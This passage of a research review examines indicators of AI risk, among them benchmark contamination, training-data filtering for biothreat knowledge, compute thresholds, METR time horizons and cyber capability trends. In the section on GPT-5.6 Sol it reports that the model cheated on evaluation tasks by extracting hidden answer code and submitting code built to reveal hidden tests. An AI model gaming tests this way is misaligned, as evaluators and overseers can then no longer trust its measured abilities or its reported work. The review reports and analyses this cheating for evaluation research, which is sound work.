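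Leaked test questions raise scores but don't necessarily change the ranking of models, though. If every developer's data contain the same leaked questions, all the scores rise together. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models answered the original questions of four tests and reworded versions of them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When they added a model deliberately trained on one of the tests, it fell 17 places on the reworded questions, which shows that the method can detect this kind of cheating.

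Their models date from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and there is evidence that the problem has since become less even. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models (models that have been pre-trained but not post-trained). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the test's next questions, in order and with the correct answers. One question included a spelling mistake from the original. The model wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, 80% of GSM8k and 35% of GPQA this way.

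The researchers then recalculated the average score on 20 tests, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

With this correction, ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the correction lowers scores too much, because a model might well have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's score on HumanEval falls from 100% to 4%, which can't be a fair estimate of its programming ability. ERNIE's real average could be anywhere between 69 and 85, a range that includes the scores of all three rivals. The correction can also miss leaks, since a model may have memorized a question without writing it out.

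DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscored Grok-3 on GPQA with far less compute. Its smaller relative, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, did not reproduce any GPQA questions, so contamination in pre-training is a less likely explanation of that result. The questions could still have entered the data in post-training.

The same researchers used tests of programming agents to look for signs that test material had leaked into post-training data. On 9 of 63 tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden part of the test, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. On another set of 89 tasks, its success rate fell from 84% to 68% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 76% to 63%, so Kimi's lead shrank from 8 percentage points to 5.5. Some of the fall may be because the modified tasks are harder.

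When judging capability from data or compute, contamination is mainly a problem for comparing individual models. It could easily make one developer look several times as efficient as another, but it is unlikely to have created the broad relation between compute and test scores.

### What happens when developers remove a subject

The content of the data is more directly connected to risk, because a model can't memorise facts that are missing from its training data. The clearest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models that were identical except that some were trained on data without text related to biological threats.

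The researchers built a list of specialist terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training collection. A more selective filter passed them to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The researchers trained every model, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, replacing the deleted documents with other text. An outsider who knew only the training compute and the size of the data set could not have told the models apart.

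The researchers tested the models on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They used multiple-choice questions and a second format in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing gets about 25% of answers right in both formats.

| Test | Unfiltered data | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
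| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

On average, the filter removed about two-thirds of the threat-related knowledge that the unfiltered model showed above chance, and general performance hardly changed. The more selective filter removed almost as much, and general performance rose slightly, to 57.4%. Even this filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

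Filtering was also harder to undo than the safeguards developers add after pre-training. Those safeguards tend to suppress knowledge without removing it, so a little further training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training on the removed subject as models with such safeguards.

But filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody supplies. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well. This is a serious limitation for a model that can search the web or read scientific papers while it works. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could also find the information without the model. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might also help the person understand and combine what they find.

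The models were also small and, according to the researchers, not competitive with other open models of similar size. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, and a correct answer does not show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Nobody has published a similar experiment on a frontier model, which might work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it has learned.

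In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), loss on the removed subject fell more slowly with compute in models trained on filtered data than in models trained on unfiltered data, so the gap between them widens with scale. Suppose, as an invented example, that the exponent in the scaling law is 20% smaller for the filtered models. A hundredfold increase in compute would then improve their knowledge of the removed subject only as much as a 40-fold increase would improve an unfiltered model's. A separate experiment on protein models showed the same pattern.

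Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for a model's general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that a model can produce insults without any specialist knowledge, and may need to have seen harmful text to recognise and refuse it. Scientific facts come from few documents, so deleting those has a large effect.

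### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, and the ESM models learn to fill in missing parts of proteins. Scientists use them for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are much smaller than frontier language models, and their developers usually publish the parameters. The models could also help people design dangerous pathogens.

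The developers of two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3, left out some viral data for this reason. Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). The open version of ESM3 excludes a large set of viral proteins. ESM3's developers found that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse on other proteins. Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody knows how much the exclusion affected it.

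Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained protein models in pairs, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same number of tokens. Leaving out viral proteins reduced performance on them, while performance on other proteins stayed about the same. The reduction was greater for larger models, because the unfiltered models improved rapidly on viral proteins as they grew, while the filtered ones improved only a fraction as much.

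Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance with a modest amount of compute, even in the largest model. Larger models needed more compute, but not enough to be much of an obstacle to someone with the data and expertise. A regulator therefore can't assume that excluding data from an open-weight model's training will still limit the model after others have modified it.

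President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The lower threshold makes sense because a specialised model can become very good at its one subject with little compute, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed every model of this kind.

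Even a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have missed some relevant models. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, an eighteenth of the threshold, and was large enough to show a clear difference between training on filtered and unfiltered data. The rule also did not depend on which sequences a developer used. A model trained only on plant genomes would have counted in the same way as one trained on human viruses, and leaving out all the viral data would not have changed a model's status. A language model that learned its biology from scientific papers was subject to the general threshold of 10²⁶ instead.

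The word "primarily" would also have caused trouble, because a developer could train one model on a mixture of scientific text and protein sequences, and the order did not say how to measure the share of each. Still, the order applied a stricter standard to a subject in which a small model might be dangerous, and a plain compute threshold can't do that.

### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders know much less about the training data of leading closed models than about their compute. They can make rough estimates of compute from chips, electricity use and spending, but training data leaves no comparable physical trace.

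Open-weight developers disclose more, and many publish token counts, but a token count doesn't show which documents the developer used. Researchers who want to know that depend on the few projects that publish their training data, such as DataComp-LM. O'Brien and colleagues also released their training data, but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

Developers say little about how they filter training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned removing harmful content before pre-training, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

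People can learn something about a model's training data by questioning the model. The researchers who exposed the leaked test questions did so without access to Baidu's training data, but they needed a base model that they could run without the usual stopping rules. Companies that offer a closed model as an online service rarely allow that. Questioning is also better at showing that something was in the data than that it was absent. If a model gives no answer about a dangerous subject, the subject may be missing from its training data, or its developer may have trained it to refuse.

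The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure than this. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers the main data sources, including the web domains that supplied the most text, and the amount of data in broad ranges. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation, which covers how they selected and filtered the data. This documentation is not public, but developers must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

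The public summary is most useful to people such as copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. It would be much less useful for judging whether a model has dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models on data from the same collections, using the same number of tokens, so the models' summaries could look almost identical.

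## How is a model's autonomy measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Testers can measure a model's autonomy directly by giving the trained model work to do. But they need separate measurements for its ability to complete long tasks without help and for its permitted autonomy, which is the freedom an operator grants it.

### Ability and permission

Most research on permitted autonomy concerns agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act, such as by running code or sending messages. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three levels, the user is, in turn, a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who gives guidance, and an approver who decides only on consequential steps. At the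 highest level, the user is an observer who can do little except stop the agent.

Feng and colleagues show how a change in product design alone could lead the same model, with the same tools, to handle a request for research on the economic effects of AI at different levels of autonomy. If the user acts as an operator, the model suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. If the user acts as a consultant, the model plans and carries out the research itself and asks the user for advice on what to read.

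*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates each agent on two five-point scales, one for ability and one for permission. An agent's ability sets the highest permission it may receive. The company decides how far below that limit to stay, depending on the possible harm, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. A coding agent's changes are usually easy to undo, while an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant could do permanent damage. The limit is only company policy, though, and another operator could give a weak agent complete freedom.

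Other scales mix the two meanings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reserves its highest level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control, which describes both what the system can do and how people supervise it. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a published autonomy score usually measures ability.

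The best data on how much autonomy users allow come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses how people use its models, including through its programming agent, Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it.

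Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users allow them. One reason is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users were making fuller use of existing abilities. Anthropic also contrasts these turns with the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in tests, which would take a person five hours, but it acknowledges that the two figures aren't comparable. The model might do the same work in much less time.

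Permitted autonomy is also a poor guide to risk by itself. Anthropic had Claude rate about a million agent actions for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine system monitoring averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. People often leave agents unsupervised because the work is harmless. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes rating an agent from the code that controls it, without running it. An inspector could find a missing approval step that way, but would still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

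### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used measure of ability is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures it in four steps.

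1. METR collects tasks that a program can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anything from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, complete the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If there are no successful times, a researcher estimates the length.
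3. The model attempts each task several times, within a limit on tokens and time, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. A program fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.

METR (2026) gives the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the capability index uses. The program fits h and β to the model's results. Under this formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

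If a model has h = 4 hours and β = 0.5, its odds of success halve each time the task length quadruples.

| Task length for a skilled person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The 50% horizon is 4 hours, but the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and because the curve is so shallow, the model reaches those odds only on much shorter tasks. With β = 1, the 80% horizon would be an hour. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

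A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a four-hour horizon won't necessarily have a 50% chance of completing a given four-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

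Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its present tasks. One of the method's main authors estimates, in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026), that this would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible because of mistakes in the test, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

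### From minutes to more than 16 hours

METR's estimates have grown more than 200-fold since GPT-4. The first five rows below are from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
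| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the range METR considers reliable |

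In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting program, which had penalised steep curves. This had made every curve too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%. Only the last two rows of the table include it, so the table slightly understates the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and its January figures put the doubling time since the start of 2024 at 89 days. The choice of tasks affects this rate. When METR enlarged the task set, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for the same models.

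### Too few long tasks

The estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. Estimates above 16 hours therefore depend heavily on the shape of a curve that METR fitted mostly to shorter tasks.

METR's March analysis shows how far the estimate for Opus 4.6 moves under different choices.

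| How METR calculates the estimate | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors in their lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

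The 9-hour figure is the strangest, because improving the model's results on short tasks lowers its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be very easy for it. The fitted curve has to be shallow to match those failures, so it falls slowly at long task lengths and crosses 50% later. If the short tasks are all successes, the curve can be steeper, which almost doubles the 80% horizon but lowers the 50% horizon.

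The adjustment for task lengths matters because people's times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR stresses that the size of the adjustment is very uncertain.

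The difference on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the difference reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

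Still, errors of this size hardly affect the long-run trend. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were six hours, the doubling time since GPT-4 would be a little over five months instead of four and a half. But the same errors make it impossible to rank models with similar horizons. The intervals for GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all overlap, so no one could tell with confidence whether a rule for models with horizons above six hours applied to any of them.

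### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

An even larger discrepancy arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

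METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheats as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours.

Marking an attempt as a failure because the model cheated can understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

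METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Because its measure of autonomy had failed, it used evidence of general capability instead, namely other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

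### Elicitation and computing budget

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. METR first tries the model on a small set of tasks to choose agent software, which gives the model tools and manages its steps. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't test every notable model. Its public list, as updated in May 2026, has no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

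METR compared two sets of agent software on its original tasks. Switching from one to the other lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Random variation could account for some of these differences, and three models that METR tested on the newer tasks had nearly the same horizons with either set of software. A standard setup is probably good enough for following the trend, but it could understate the ability of a model it doesn't suit.

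A larger computing budget could make more difference, especially if the agent can retry a task and recognise a correct answer. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of tasks near its horizon, so repeated attempts might raise its success rate there from about 50% to 67%, which would double the odds of success. In the worked example, doubling the odds at every task length would raise the horizon from four hours to 16. With the steeper curve for Opus 4.6, it would roughly triple the horizon.

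METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, but each published horizon still reflects only one choice of budget and number of attempts.

### Does the horizon carry over to real work?

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions, need no previous knowledge of a project and produce results that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Developers also train their models heavily on problems that a program can check, so METR's tasks may favour the kind of work models have practised most.

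Horizons differ greatly between fields too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, but those for screen use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. Human working time isn't always a good measure of how difficult a task is for a model. On a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although more expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

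Even within programming, a long horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent saves people time. A summary called *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%. At that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a person needs T minutes to do a task alone, spends s minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, and has to start again if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

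s + (1 − p) × T

Delegating a task to a model saves time on average only when s, the time spent on instructions and checking, is less than p × T, the model's chance of success multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task alone. For a one-hour task with a 50% chance of success, instructions and checking must take less than half an hour. An expert who already knows the code may finish the task quickly alone, which leaves less time for instructions and checking.

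Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the gap has persisted. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its agents succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, and OpenAI updated its own in November. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

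Part of that 33-fold gap comes from the forecasts. The higher figure, almost nine hours, is an extrapolation from the capability index. The longest 80% horizon that METR had measured in the chart Naam shows was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes. But OpenAI's latest data cover newer models, which ought to have done better than Mythos Preview.

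The length METR lists for a task also depends on who is timed doing it. METR's testers are skilled but new to each project, and Naam says that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR lists as four hours could then take a company's own researcher as little as 24 minutes.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. If 10% of the tasks in the worked example were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall from 15 minutes to less than 4, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 4 hours to about 2.6. If a fifth were impossible, the model could never complete more than 80% of the tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but nobody can know exactly how many of the researchers' requests were unreasonable.

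Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would imply. A constant difference between specialists and newcomers can't explain the slower growth. But four months is a short period, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved.

People who trust the trend don't generally trust the individual figures. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 literally. But in January 2026 she had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's note on limitations also defends the long-run growth rate, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors hardly affect the slope.

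A 15-fold gap is just under four doublings. If real-world horizons double every four to seven months, as measured ones do, they would reach today's measured level in 16 to 27 months. If they grow more slowly, the gap will widen and the benchmark will become a steadily worse guide to real work. A few more years of data like OpenAI's could show which is happening, provided companies keep publishing it and don't change the mix of tasks too much.

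METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research. METR made its tests harder by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by these weaknesses.

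### Does autonomy add anything to general capability?

Across models from different years, a model's horizon is closely related to its general capability. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model's horizon could be predicted from its general capability, a regulator would learn little from testing both.

That relation exaggerates how well the index would distinguish between current rivals. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. It warns that correlations will be higher for benchmarks covering a long period, including METR's time horizons, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The benchmarks in that comparison are also inputs to the index, so they would correlate with it to some extent anyway.

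How recent models rank can depend on the type of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. By the five-point rule, Astra's 80% horizon should be about 1.3 times as long as Fable's. But Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software-engineering benchmarks, which suggests that it might do better on METR's tasks, since most of them involve software. METR's intervals are far too wide to detect a difference of that size.

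A time horizon therefore adds little to a ranking of the latest models, but it provides information that a general index can't. It expresses ability in hours of human work, and the tests let evaluators see how a model goes about a task. Without the long tasks, METR would not have seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to access hidden tests and answers.

Forecasts also depend on how the horizon relates to compute. Fogelson and colleagues treat the horizon as a power law in effective compute, so its doubling time depends on how quickly effective compute grows. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, efficiency grows 3-fold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, the effect of a slowdown in training compute growth on that doubling time depends on whether efficiency gains continue without it.

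| Growth in training compute | Doubling time if efficiency still grows 3-fold a year | Doubling time if efficiency growth slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2-fold a year | 10 months | 14 months |
| None | 16 months | No further growth |

Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes almost four doublings, which is a little over two years at the seven-month rate but more than four years at the 14-month rate. Some improvements in method are more valuable in larger training runs, as the comparison between Transformers and LSTMs showed, so efficiency gains would probably slow somewhat if compute growth slowed. A forecast that extends the horizon trend assumes that compute will keep growing as before, or that better methods will make up the difference.

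Some evidence suggests that progress can accelerate without faster growth in compute. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

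The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. If so, public horizon figures could lag behind what developers already have. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations.

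## Do these indicators track the capabilities that matter for risk?

Most of the evidence about training compute and autonomy concerns general capability or software work. The indicators can be used to predict dangerous capabilities only if models that become more capable in general also become more capable of causing harm. Models usually do, but the connection is much closer for knowledge than for practical results, and it varies by field.

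### Is there one general ability?

Models that do well in one field tend to do well in others. Epoch AI found that scores were almost as closely correlated across fields (0.68) as within them (0.79). Comparing models from different years inflates both figures, so they are only weak evidence that this year's best model for programming is also the best for virology.

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in many test scores a single number could reproduce. A researcher first rescales the benchmarks so that each has the same average and spread. A program then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for this share of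 the variation:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9, the share is 92.5%. For four unrelated benchmarks, it is 25%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a first component captures about half the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its largest weights are all positive, so a model that scores high on it does well on most benchmarks. A second component captures only slightly more variation than random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Claude models.

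A large first component could arise because models have one underlying ability, so that any improvement makes them better at everything. It could also arise because developers improve many separate abilities at the same time, since customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

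If models have one underlying ability, a dangerous capability will grow along with the rest even if the developer never works on it. If the abilities are separate, it will grow only when the developer trains it or something close to it, and a general index could easily miss it. For factual knowledge, the data-filtering experiments suggest that abilities are separate, because removing texts about biological threats greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject but hardly changed their general performance.

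*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general component of models' benchmark scores is becoming less dominant. It groups models by release period and analyses their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Models released | Number of models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
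| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is very weak evidence. Scores from four models can produce at most three components, so the first would usually explain more than half of the variation even if the scores were random. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, so there was little real difference between models to analyse. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

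He also found that the first component explained 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. When he removed the part of each score that the model's release date could predict, that share fell to 77%. A general factor therefore remains among models of similar age, but it is weaker than a comparison across several years suggests.

General benchmarks don't measure dangerous knowledge directly, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models that did better on them also tended to have more of it. The paper gave 46 models of that time a capability score, the first principal component of their results on 14 ordinary benchmarks. This score had correlations of between 0.86 and 0.91 with results on WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. (The paper reports these correlations as negative because it treats having more hazardous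 knowledge as being less safe.) The capability score also had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute.

For models up to 2024, those trained with more compute usually had more hazardous knowledge. This is the best direct evidence for using compute as an indicator of risk, but it has two limitations. The models varied widely in size, which makes any correlation stronger, and WMDP tests what a model knows, much as ordinary knowledge benchmarks do. Researchers have to test in each field whether that knowledge enables anyone to cause harm.

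### Cyberattacks

Some of the most detailed measurements are of cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates 80% time horizons for tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which means growth of 5.9-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

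AISI calculates from METR's data that 80% time horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, so the software trend alone would have given a fair idea of how quickly cyber ability was growing. The horizons estimated for individual models are less reliable, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt despite the token limit.

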